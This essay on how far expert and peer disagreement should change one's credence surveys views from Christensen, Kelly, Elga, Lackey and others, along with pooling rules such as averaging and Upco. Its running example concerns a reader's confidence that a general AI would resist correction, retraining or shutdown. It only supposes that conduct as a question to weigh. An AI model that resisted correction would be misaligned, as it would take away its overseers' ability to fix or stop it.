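# How Much to Change One's Mind About AI Risk When an Expert Disagrees

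## Treating an expert's opinion as evidence

AI researchers disagree about whether very capable AI systems will be dangerous. Some expect that systems more capable than people could escape human control, and others think that is very unlikely. Anyone with a view on this will eventually meet a thoughtful person who knows the field and disagrees. How much that should change one's confidence is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It is also a practical problem for forecasters, who often have to combine several people's opinions into one number. Philosophers and forecasters have given different answers.

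Suppose a reader of the literature on AI risk is 70% confident that a general AI will resist correction if developers make it more capable than people and train it much as they train today's models. A general AI is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and resisting correction means acting to stop people from retraining it, changing its goals or switching it off. Then a thoughtful expert who has worked on AI for years puts the probability at 10%.

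A gap like this is realistic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

### Credence, odds and one worked update

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) acknowledges that such numbers are somewhat artificial, but they make it possible to discuss cases precisely. They also broaden the meaning of "disagree" slightly, so that a person at 70% disagrees with a person at 95% even though both would say yes if asked whether the claim is true.

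Converting a credence to odds makes calculation easier. The odds are the credence in the claim divided by the credence in its denial, so a credence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a credence.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1 the supposed evidence is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule then says how to revise:

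odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the expert answers only yes or no, and gets questions of this kind right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The expert then has a 20% chance of saying "no" if the AI would resist correction, and an 80% chance if it would not. The likelihood ratio of a "no" is therefore 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter. The reader's odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 12, so their credence falls from 70% to 7/19, or about 37%, even though they have heard no new argument.

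The 80% is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not a measurement of AI experts' reliability, and the result depends heavily on it. The reader would end at about 61% if the expert were right 60% of the time, and near 11% if the expert were right 95% of the time. The calculation also discards information, because it treats the expert's 10% as a plain "no" and would have treated 40% the same way. Pooling rules, which are formulas for combining several people's credences, use the number itself.

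### Why a "safe" verdict must count if a "dangerous" one would

Before the expert speaks, the reader can work out both possible outcomes. A "yes" would multiply the odds by 4, to 28 to 3, and raise the credence to about 90%. A "no" would lower it to 37%. By the reader's own lights a "yes" is the likelier of the two, with a probability of 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The average of the two later credences, each weighted by its probability, is

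0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70

which is exactly where the reader began. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. It follows from the probability calculus that the credence a person expects to have after looking at some evidence must equal the credence they have now. If it did not, they would already have grounds for moving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with witch trials. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how their judges reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches take care to seem virtuous. Either fact alone might pass for evidence of guilt, but both cannot be, because if a good life points to witchcraft, a wicked life has to point away from it.

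Readers can easily make the mistake of treating an expert's warning about AI as strong confirmation ("even the people who build it are afraid") and an expert's reassurance as worth nothing ("they would say that, they work for the company"). Suspicion of a reassuring expert can be reasonable, but if a warning would raise the reader's estimate of the danger, reassurance has to lower it at least a little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI would resist correction, and asks an expert with a stake in the industry. This expert would say "safe" 95% of the time if the AI would accept correction, and 80% of the time even if it would not. By Bayes' rule, hearing "safe" should lower the reader's estimate to about 66%, while hearing "dangerous" should raise it to about 90%. The reader can discount the reassurance heavily because they already had about an 85% chance of hearing it.

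Someone who is 95% confident in a claim and consults an expert who is right 80% of the time would gain fewer than four percentage points if the expert agrees and lose more than twelve if the expert disagrees. Yudkowsky writes that one can only seek evidence to test a theory, never to confirm it. A person who expects the consultation to make them more confident on average has misjudged either the expert or their own current confidence.

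### Why another person's belief counts at all

This approach treats an expert rather like a thermometer with a known error rate. Chen and Worsnip defend roughly that attitude in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. A reliable instrument's reading is some evidence that what it shows is true, and they see no reason to make an exception for people. The reading can be fallible, as long as it is correct more often than it would be by chance.

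An expert's belief might count as evidence because the expert has seen things the reader has not, such as unpublished experiments, or because the expert has judged the same things better. Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed claim, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. In the AI example, the first-order evidence is the results of trials in which researchers try to retrain or shut down a model, and arguments about what the training rewards. Matheson gives a simpler example in the chapter *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. A reliable source says that butter is healthier than margarine, which is first-order evidence about butter. One then learns that the source has money in the butter trade. This is higher-order evidence, because it bears on how far to trust the source and not on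 whether butter is healthier.

Most philosophers writing on disagreement have treated it as higher-order evidence, which bears on whether one has reasoned well. If a competent person read the same papers and reached 10%, perhaps the reader misread them. Chen and Worsnip think an expert's disagreement is also ordinary testimony that the claim is false. These are different kinds of evidence, because learning that one has reasoned badly does not by itself make one's conclusion false. A reader who discovered a lifelong habit of overrating frightening arguments would have less right to their 70%, but would have learned nothing about how AI systems behave. An expert's testimony carries weight even when the two people have read different things or differ in ability, so long as the expert is generally reliable. This matters for AI because the parties often have not read the same things. In the survey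 of 111 experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. Testimony from an expert who has never met that idea can still be evidence, but it is a poor sign that the reader has misjudged the idea.

Thomas Kelly raises the most serious doubt about treating an expert's opinion as evidence in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the expert and the reader share all their evidence. If asked why the AI would accept correction, the expert would list experiments and arguments, but not their own belief, which they reached by weighing those items. If the reader adds the expert's belief to the same list, the reader seems to be counting the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the opinion it produced.

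Kelly compares the reader to an insurance company. Teenagers as a group drive recklessly, so it makes sense for the company to charge a teenager more. If the company could observe directly how recklessly a particular teenager drives, age would become irrelevant, and continuing to charge for it would be a kind of double-counting. Statisticians say that the direct facts "screen off" the age. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective. Fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there, so they add nothing once the detective knows that on other grounds. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of the expert's "no" has to take account of everything the reader already knows, and Kelly suspects that the ratio is 1 for a reader who has all the expert's evidence.

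He called the argument less than decisive, and he accepted from the start that another person's belief can properly stand in for evidence one has not seen.

Matheson replies that a reliable assessor's verdict on some evidence is a further fact, beyond the evidence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same reply with the example of a juror who has seen the forensic reports but learns something more when a forensic scientist says that they point to the defendant. Matheson attributes the expert's failure to cite their own belief to manners, because people seldom list what their listeners already know, and offering oneself as an authority sounds conceited.

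Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* seems to have the better explanation. If I add up a bill in my head and get 43, noticing that I got 43 gives me no further reason to trust the sum, because my calculation can't check itself. If a reliable friend also gets 43, I do have further reason, because the friend's calculation is a check on mine. So the expert is right not to count their own belief as evidence, but the reader may still count it.

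Another of Christensen's cases shows where the insurance comparison fails. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that damages people's algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that he has swallowed the real pill, he ought to be much less sure of his answer to an algebra problem, even though he can see the whole problem and the pill has no bearing on the correct answer. An insurer who watches a teenager drive sees directly the recklessness that age only roughly indicated. Kelly would be right about a perfect reasoner who had all the evidence, but somebody who has read every paper on AI risk still has to work out what the papers show together, and may well get such a tangled question wrong. The expert's opinion is informative to the extent that this reader might have misjudged the evidence.

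His worry still holds as a practical caution. A reader who already lowered their estimate to 70% because "plenty of researchers think this is nonsense" should not divide the odds by the full 4 when they meet one of those researchers. Nor should a reader apply the full factor after hearing the expert's best argument and revising for it.

### The right response, the right credence and the right action

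Now suppose the reader reached 70% carelessly, after skimming a few alarming articles, and a fair reading of the evidence available to them would have supported 20%. The expert says "no", and the reader divides the odds by 4 and arrives at 37%. Whether that was rational depends on whether one is asking about the update or the resulting belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man named Jack who hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder in the house, though he has three cats and two dogs and should know better. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is sensible given what he already believed, but the belief he ends up with is still foolish. Similarly, the reader responded correctly to the expert's verdict but ended with a credence that the evidence does not justify. If the reader had started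 at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same "no" would have lowered the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

Christensen uses this distinction to defend rules for responding to disagreement against the complaint that they make badly founded opinions count as rational. He argues that taking correct account of one piece of evidence is not the same as having rational beliefs all things considered, and that nobody should expect a rule about disagreement to undo every earlier mistake. The distinction also applies when the reader starts out right. If the reader's 70% was a careful and correct reading of the evidence and the expert is wrong, a reader who drops to 37% has been misled but not unreasonable in doing so.

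A person can suspend judgment on a question of fact but not on what to do. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can decline to say which is better, but if she deliberates for days, she has in effect decided against surgery.

The size of the stakes should also affect the decision, but not the credence. A precaution that would reliably prevent some harm is worth taking whenever the credence multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost. At a credence of 70%, the harm has to be about 1.4 times the cost of the precaution, and at 37%, about 2.7 times. If the harm is a hundred times the cost, the reader should take the precaution both before and after hearing from the expert, and the expert, at 10%, should take it too. This may be part of why 78% of the 111 experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about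 catastrophic risks, even though the group was divided over whether AI is a controllable tool.

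## Disagreement between people who are equally well placed

An expert who has spent years on AI may know more than the reader, and that could be reason enough to defer. Philosophers who write about disagreement usually set this reason aside first, to see how much the disagreement alone should change someone's mind. Suppose the person at 10% has read the same papers as the reader at 70%, has thought about them for as long, and is neither cleverer nor less biased. Is the reader still justified in staying at 70%?

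### What makes someone a peer

Philosophers call someone who is equally well placed to judge a question an epistemic peer, but they do not all define the term the same way. Kelly defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that the reader counts someone as a peer about a claim if the reader thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it.

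The condition "should the two of them disagree" matters, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In the first, someone is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is just as likely to judge the question correctly, because Taylor knows and respects the same expert consensus. But if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, this person would be over 95% confident that Taylor was wrong. Taylor is therefore an equal in general, but not given that they disagree. In the second, two students, Janice and Danny, often get different answers to their mathematics homework. When they have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. If Danny learns that Janice has a different answer to the next problem, he has no reason to favour his own, so she is his equal both in general and given that they disagree.

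Bayes' rule explains the difference. Suppose the believer in global warming is 95% confident, which is odds of 19 to 1, and Taylor gets such questions right 95% of the time. If Taylor's judgment were independent of the believer's, her "no" would have a likelihood ratio of 1/19 and would bring the believer down to even odds. The believer can stay near 95% only because they both rely on the consensus, so if the consensus is wrong, Taylor will probably be wrong too. Her "no" is then about as improbable if the planet is not warming as if it is, so it suggests a mistake on her part rather than anything about the climate.

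The reader should ask which of the two would be more likely to have made a mistake if they ended up sixty percentage points apart on this particular claim, not just whether the other person is generally as good a judge.

Exact equality is rare, and people can seldom verify it. The encyclopedia lists eight factors that affect how well placed someone is, including background knowledge, time spent, distractions and biases, and two people will rarely match on all of them. It compares peers to people who weigh exactly the same. Few pairs do, but very often we don't know which of two people is heavier, and for most decisions we should make the same choice in either case. If that is right, a reader who has no idea whether the dissenter is better or worse placed should respond as they would to a peer.

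### The equal weight view and its three premises

The best-known case in this literature comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they have differed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as confident as usual. Christensen thinks the first friend should clearly become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45. He adds, a little more cautiously, that the two answers now deserve roughly equal credence.

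The friends compromise on how confident to be. They do not have to believe that the share is $44, an answer neither of them reached.

This is the equal weight view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three premises:

- Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees about a claim is a reason to think one is mistaken about it.
- Equal weight: this reason is just as strong as the reason that one's own opinion provides for thinking oneself right.
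- Independence: any reason for discounting the peer's opinion must come from outside the disagreement. The first friend may discount $45 because the other friend has been drinking, but not because the answer is $43.

Philosophers call a view conciliatory if it holds that one should move towards the opinion of a dissenting peer, and steadfast if it holds that one may keep one's own. Christensen thinks the two camps are divided by the independence principle. Without it, a person could reason that the dissenter must have made a mistake this time, because the claim is true and the dissenter denies it. A layman could dismiss a whole field of experts in the same way.

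Elga supports the equal weight view by asking what would follow if it were false. Two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of close finishes without learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would be very confident of being the better judge. But he has only compared his opinions with the other's and sided with himself each time. Elga finds that confidence absurd, even if he really is the better judge, because nothing he has seen shows it.

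Some disagreements do look one-sided. Suppose the second friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill. The first friend hardly needs to change his mind, even though he has not seen the other drinking. Christensen reconciles this with the independence principle by noting that the first friend has checked his answer against common sense, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has good reason to think the other has not. Someone could accept this about how the two friends reasoned without knowing the right share.

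In Elga's statement of the view, a person who learns of a disagreement should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the issue through, given everything they have since learned about the circumstances. Those may include hot weather that muddles one party's thinking, or the fact that one party finds the other's answer insane. If each finds the other's answer insane, and each has been right about equally often in past disputes of this kind, they are again equally likely to be right.

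### Evidence one cannot share, and evidence that permits two answers

Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher of religion and metaphysics, rejects the premise that a peer's disagreement defeats one's justification for a belief. In the encyclopedia's account of his view, a person may have an insight that they cannot put into words and that a peer who disagrees lacks. A reader at 70% might feel this way after months of working with language models, if the systems have come to seem evasive in a way that transcripts don't quite capture.

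Richard Feldman answers with an example in which two people look out of a window at a quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle of it, and the other, whose eyesight is just as good, sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, so both have private evidence, but each should still become much less sure. Private evidence helps only someone who has a special reason to think theirs is better than the other person's. The 10% expert may also have worked with the models for months and come away with a sense they can't put into words either, that the models are harmless.

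One can also resist changing one's mind by arguing that neither person need have made a mistake. The equal weight view seems to assume the uniqueness thesis, which says that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a given claim. Permissivists deny this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) describes someone with a credence of 0.7 who meets a person with the same evidence and a slightly lower credence. Both thought before they met that either credence was reasonable, and they still do, so it is hard to see why either should change theirs. Kelly also notes that the uniqueness thesis is a strong claim if belief is measured in exact degrees. In Bayesian terms, it would require all perfectly rational people to start with the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, which even most strict Bayesians do not require.

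Christensen argues against permissivism by imagining two doctors who share a practice and a dangerously ill patient. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the symptoms a little better. One doctor is 65% confident in A, the other is 65% confident in B, and the treatment that A calls for is excruciating. Suppose the first doctor considers ordering it while granting that the colleague's opposite conclusion has just as much support. If the colleague's way of weighing simplicity against fit is generally as accurate as the first doctor's, the first doctor has no reason to think A is more likely than B in this case. If the colleague's way is less accurate, it is not equally rational.

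I think Christensen's argument is strong when the answer matters, but it does not show that evidence always supports only one probability. Some defenders of the equal weight view hold that it never depended on this uniqueness thesis. Whether the thesis is true may not matter much for AI risk. The evidence plausibly permits both 70% and 67%, but if it permits both 70% and 10%, it barely constrains the answer, and neither party has much reason to be confident.

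### Trusting one's own judgment

A person could accept that a peer's dissent deserves some weight and still give it less than their own opinion. Few philosophers think an opinion gains weight merely by being one's own, but several appeal to self-trust. Richard Foley holds that people are entitled to rely on the faculties they have confidence in, even when someone else challenges those faculties. Ralph Wedgwood thinks it is rational to have a basic trust in one's own mind that one does not have in other people's.

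Christensen tests this with two weather forecasters who trained together, have equally good records and study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Before starting work, each would have agreed that if they reached these figures, each was equally likely to have made a mistake. Each also knew that they would find their own reasoning convincing by then, so finding it convincing now is no reason to change that judgment. He makes a similar point about two watches of the same make that show 4:10 and 4:20, where the person wearing the 4:10 watch shouldn't trust it more because it is on their own wrist.

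The encyclopedia adds that if self-trust could settle a dispute with a peer, it should also settle one with an expert, but almost everyone agrees that a novice should move toward the expert's view. The disputed claim may still seem true. Alvin Plantinga emphasized this, arguing that a fallible person can do no better than go with how things seem. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer to people who have measured both, and they would be wrong to believe it is.

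### Dismissing a dissenter by one's own reasoning

Kelly argues against the independence principle using the case of a Holocaust denier. Someone has a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and meets a man who denies it because he is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Under the principle, the believer may not use their reasons for thinking it happened to discount the man's view. Kelly doubts that the believer would have enough other reasons to discount it. Without them, the believer would have to become much less confident that the Holocaust happened.

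His example contains part of the reply. Christensen notes that everyone in this debate lets a dissenter's unfamiliarity with the evidence count against him, and one can find out that a man has never read the records without deciding what they prove. A denier who has read widely is a harder case, but Christensen's treatment of the $450 bill seems to help. A belief supported by many separate records and witnesses rests on a very reliable kind of reasoning, and two people who both reasoned that way would be unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. Christensen also allows the use of general knowledge about how people go wrong. If a friend is sure she is the messiah, one can discount her opinion because that belief is a recognised sign of derangement.

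None of these replies helps much against a sane, well-read AI researcher whose estimate is 10%. Elga developed another to answer the complaint that equal weight makes people spineless, because nobody could hold a firm opinion on any controversial subject if everyone had to split the difference with every thoughtful dissenter.

Elga contrasts a long multiplication problem with a dispute about abortion. A person can judge a friend's skill at multiplication without knowing the answer to this particular problem. Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics, disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and whether rights matter in ethics. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she does not consider Beth a peer on abortion. If she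 sets aside her reasoning about all of these questions, she gives up so much of her outlook that there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Elga concludes that in either case the equal weight view does not require Ann to suspend judgment.

Disagreement about AI risk looks more like disagreement about abortion than disagreement about multiplication. The two clusters in the survey of 111 experts suggest that opinions on related questions about AI risk tend to go together, and some experts probably disagree even about what counts as evidence. A reader may think the 10% expert is wrong about what training rewards, whether models have goals and how far to trust theoretical arguments. That reader could follow Elga and say that this expert is not a peer on whether models would resist correction.

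Oddly, this defence excuses people from revising their views when their disagreement is deepest, but requires them to when they differ on one narrow point. It may also fail even for deep disagreements. Once Ann has set aside so much that she has no opinion of Beth's reliability, she has no reason to favour herself over Beth. If the encyclopedia is right that someone with no reason to favour either party should respond as they would to a peer, Ann should still revise her view. Readers should therefore be slow to use Elga's defence, though it shows why outside evidence of reliability, such as a record of predictions, is so useful in a dispute that spans many issues.

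### May the person who reasoned well stand firm?

In his 2005 paper Kelly defended what Elga calls the right reasons view. Suppose two peers share a body of evidence that in fact supports a claim, but one believes the claim and the other denies it. Once they meet, they have the original evidence plus two new facts: one competent person believes the claim, and another denies it. These two facts are equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions, so they cancel out. The original evidence still supports the claim, so the believer may keep believing it, and the other should come to believe it. Kelly adds that the believer need not think less of the other's ability, just as a chess player can win a game against someone of equal skill.

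Michael Titelbaum reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from the principle that mistakes about rationality are failures of rationality. If someone has responded correctly to the evidence, it would always be irrational for them to conclude that they had responded incorrectly, however many people urged them to. On his view, then, misleading evidence about their reasoning cannot make a correct response incorrect.

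Kelly's cancelling argument depends on whether the believer's own opinion counted as evidence before the peer disagreed. If the fact that a competent person believed the claim was already part of the evidence, the peer's dissent removes some of the support the believer used to have. Kelly's view also conflicts with what most people think about the restaurant bill, which is that the friend who got $43 should lose confidence even if $43 is correct.

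By 2011 Kelly had given up the idea that someone who reasons correctly may ignore a peer altogether, and his own example is probably the best argument against it. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to a colleague, who studies it carefully and declares it unsound. Other colleagues, each consulted separately, give the same verdict, and eventually the whole profession agrees with them. The proof is in fact sound, but she would be unreasonable to remain almost certain. If she could give the first colleague's opinion no weight, she would be just as confident when she consulted the second, and the same would be true of each colleague after that, so no number of dissenters would lower her confidence.

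In 2005, Kelly asked why it should matter whether dissenters actually exist. If a tyrant killed everyone who held the opposing view, the survivors' case would be no stronger, and the arguments against it would be as good as before. Christensen replies that a merely possible dissenter shows only that people can make mistakes, which everyone already knew, whereas an actual dissenter shows that somebody has made one. The tyrant's victims had already provided that evidence, and killing them does not remove it.

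### How strong the case was beforehand

Jennifer Lackey agrees that the friends at the restaurant should conciliate, but thinks other cases are different. In her example, she adds up how many colleagues are going to a conference and remarks that two and two make four. Harry, a colleague of six years, replies that they do not. It would be ridiculous for her to become less sure of the sum. On her justificationist view, the right response depends on how well justified the belief was before she learned of the disagreement. Because her belief was very well justified, she has grounds to conclude that something is wrong with Harry. Those grounds are stronger because she can tell that she is sober, sincere and paying attention, and cannot be as sure that he is.

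Christensen objects with the example of a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, which the holder adds up to get the number entered in the draw. A man is 99.9999% confident that his friend's ticket has lost. He adds up her numbers and finds that the total doesn't match the winning number. Then she adds them up and says that she has won. If he can rule out a joke, he should become far less confident that she lost, even though his confidence was as well justified as a belief about a lottery can be.

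Some arithmetic, which is not Christensen's, shows how far. Suppose each of them adds wrongly one time in a hundred, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If the ticket lost, she made an error that happened to produce the winning number. An error is about as unlikely to do that as her ticket was to win in the first place, so he should be about 50% confident that she has won.

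His high justification did not protect him, because it came from a general fact about lotteries that she knew as well as he did, and they disagreed about the addition. Lackey's case seems to differ because no ordinary slip explains how a competent adult could deny that two and two make four, so Harry is probably joking or unwell. Defenders of equal weight can agree with Lackey about that. Her knowledge that she is sober and attentive does not depend on the disputed sum, so she can use it without violating the independence principle.

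### Counting the evidence as well as the opinions

Kelly gave up the right reasons view for the total evidence view, which holds that what a person should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the opinions of those who disagree. He objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. A chemist treats red litmus paper as evidence of acid because the colour is a reliable sign, and someone else's belief is evidence for the same reason. Kelly sees no ground for counting only the beliefs, and ignoring evidence like the litmus paper, once two peers learn each other's views.

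He describes two people who both misjudge their evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. He argues that if the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them, but that "it is dubious that rational belief is so easy to come by."

One answer is Christensen's distinction between responding correctly to one piece of evidence and holding a belief that is rational overall. The two people responded properly to each other but are still wrong about the evidence. Kelly anticipated this answer. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2, one person is at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and both move to 0.5. On Christensen's account, the first person's 0.5 is reasonable and the second person's is not. But they now have the same evidence and the same credence, so it is hard to see how only one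 of them can be reasonable.

Christensen replies that the same facts should affect people differently, because only someone else's verdict can serve as a check on one's own. The person who read the evidence correctly learns that a peer got 0.8, which should raise her estimate from 0.2. For the person who misread it, the evidence and the peer's verdict both point to 0.2, so he has no good reason to stop at 0.5. A bystander who had the evidence and heard both verdicts should end up somewhere below 0.5, because only one of the verdicts agrees with the evidence.

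The two sides are not far apart. Christensen accepts that the pair who settled on 0.8 hold an irrational belief, and Kelly accepts that even a perfect reasoner must move somewhat towards a peer's opinion. Kelly also holds that as more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence, until the original evidence hardly matters and his view gives nearly the same results as the equal weight view. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, favours a moderate position on which moderate versions of the conciliatory and steadfast views converge. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the open question is instead whether evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's beliefs about the world at all. If it should, the conciliatory view probably follows.

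### Five answers for the reader at 70%

The views give different answers to a reader at 70% who meets a peer at 10%, and they depend on different facts.

| View | Where the reader should end up | What the reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | About 40%, if equal weight means a simple average | Whether, leaving the disputed reasoning aside, each would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed |
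| Steadfast, from self-trust | Still at 70%, or somewhere between 40% and 70% | Whether self-trust really justifies extra weight for one's own opinion |
| Right reasons | At whatever the shared evidence supports: 70% if the reader judged it correctly, 10% if the peer did | What the evidence supports |
| Justificationist | Near 40%, because 70% on a contested question is not like being sure of 2 + 2 | How well justified the 70% was, and whether either person was joking, tired or confused |
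| Total evidence | Between 40% and 70% if the evidence supports 70%; between 10% and 40% if it supports 10% | What the evidence supports, and how strong it is compared with the two opinions |

The 40% figure is a rough guide, since averaging has formal problems. With several peers, for instance, the result can depend on the order in which one meets them. Giving equal weight also does not always mean averaging. Christensen points out that someone who is 92% confident and meets a peer who is 91% confident should probably become more confident, since the peer's similar result is a sign that neither of them made a mistake.

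The right reasons view is hard to use as advice, because a reader who knew what the evidence supports would not need to consult anyone. It works better as a standard for an outsider who already knows the answer and is judging which of the two people reasoned well.

The total evidence view has a milder form of the same trouble. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the evidence supports 70% and that it supports 10%. The midpoints of the upper and lower ranges in the table are 55% and 25%, which again average 40%. Kelly would answer that people who reason well can recognize that they have done so, and the mathematician with a sound proof does have something her critics lack. But it is less clear that anyone has the equivalent of a proof about how future AI systems will behave. So in practice, I think a reader who really regards the other person as a peer should move most of the way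 to the middle, whichever of the last two views is correct.

### Disagreement about disagreement

Philosophers who are clearly peers disagree about how to respond to peer disagreement, which is a particular problem for conciliatory views. Suppose the reader is 90% confident in the equal weight view and meets an equally able epistemologist who gives it 10%. The view implies that the reader should drop to 50%, and further meetings could take them lower. Plantinga called such views "self-referentially inconsistent". Lackey's view and Kelly's later one face the same problem, since both require people to conciliate in at least some cases. The right reasons view avoids it. Kelly wrote in 2005 that the number of able people who rejected his thesis unsettled him, but that by his own theory this was no reason to doubt it. He made little of this consistency, remarking that if he ever gave in to the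 pressure, his later self could congratulate itself on having responded rationally to disagreement.

A rule can be true even if circumstances arise in which nobody could reasonably believe it. Christensen replies in *Disagreement as Evidence* that some principles nobody wants to give up have the same feature. One of them, which he calls Minimal Humility, concerns a person who has thought casually about a claim for ten minutes and decided that it is correct. The person then learns that a thousand people, most of them much cleverer and better informed, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously decided that it is false. According to the principle, the person is no longer justified in believing the claim. If a thousand such people rejected Minimal Humility itself, a casual thinker would, by that same principle, no longer be justified in believing it, yet this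 hardly shows that a casual thinker may ignore a thousand experts. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) extends the point. If undermining itself were enough to refute the conciliatory view, the same objection would refute almost every other view of disagreement, as well as a wide range of views on which people should take evidence of their own errors seriously.

Elga gave a different answer in 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He agreed that a conciliatory rule that applied to itself would be incoherent, because in some cases it would tell people both to follow it and to abandon it for a rule with different instructions. He proposed exempting the rule from itself, on the grounds that any fundamental principle of reasoning has to require dogmatism about its own correctness. People should then conciliate about restaurant bills, the weather and AI, but stand firm about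 the rule.

Critics find the exception arbitrary, since a steadfast philosopher could claim the same exception. John Pittard answers that some stubbornness is unavoidable. Someone who lowers their confidence in the rule because peers reject it defers about the belief but holds firm in reasoning the conciliatory way, while someone who keeps full confidence in the rule holds firm about the belief itself. He concludes that holding firm about the rule is no worse than the alternative.

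Christensen's reply seems to me the safer of the two, because it needs no special exemption and leaves room for doubt about the rule. That doubt does not justify the reader in returning to 70%, because someone who is only half convinced by the equal weight view still has a substantial chance of being wrong to keep their original estimate, and would need some reason to think that one of the steadfast views is correct. Christensen seems to share this doubt. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said that he was significantly less confident in the conciliatory view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and that he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

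## Calculating the size of the change

Averaging is only one way to give two opinions equal weight. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that equal weight requires only that the result stay the same if the two people swap credences. Many pooling rules meet that condition. Here are three of them, with p for the reader's credence of 70% (odds of 7/3) and q for the expert's credence of 10% (odds of 1/9).

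| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (p + q) / 2 | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | combined odds = √(reader's odds × expert's odds) = √(7/27) ≈ 0.51 | about 34% |
| Upco | combined odds = reader's odds × expert's odds = 7/27 | about 21% |

Easwaran and colleagues named the rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", and trace its formula to an 1857 article by George Boole. For credences p and q, the formula is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)), which here is 0.07 / 0.34.

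All three results are below 50%, so a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is more likely than not could use any of them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, warn that a test that counts only correct yes-or-no answers can therefore fail to tell such rules apart. The difference still matters for precautions, because the harm has to be 2.5 times the cost of a precaution to justify it at 40%, but nearly five times the cost at 21%.

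### Why the three answers differ

The right rule for combining two people's estimates depends on how they arrived at them. Suppose a new paper reports trials in which models resisted retraining, and its results are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If only the reader sees the paper, the reader's odds triple. The combined odds should also triple, because the pair has gained one piece of evidence. Upco triples them, while the geometric mean raises them only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

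Now suppose both people read the paper and each person's odds triple. The combined odds should triple too, because there is only one paper. The geometric mean gives this result, but upco multiplies the combined odds by nine because it counts the paper twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits this distinction to Dietrich and List, who showed that geometric pooling is better when people share the same information, and multiplication when they hold separate information.

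Averaging fits a third situation, in which one of the two numbers is right and the reader can't tell which. If 70% and 10% are equally likely to be the correct figure, the reader's credence should be 40%.

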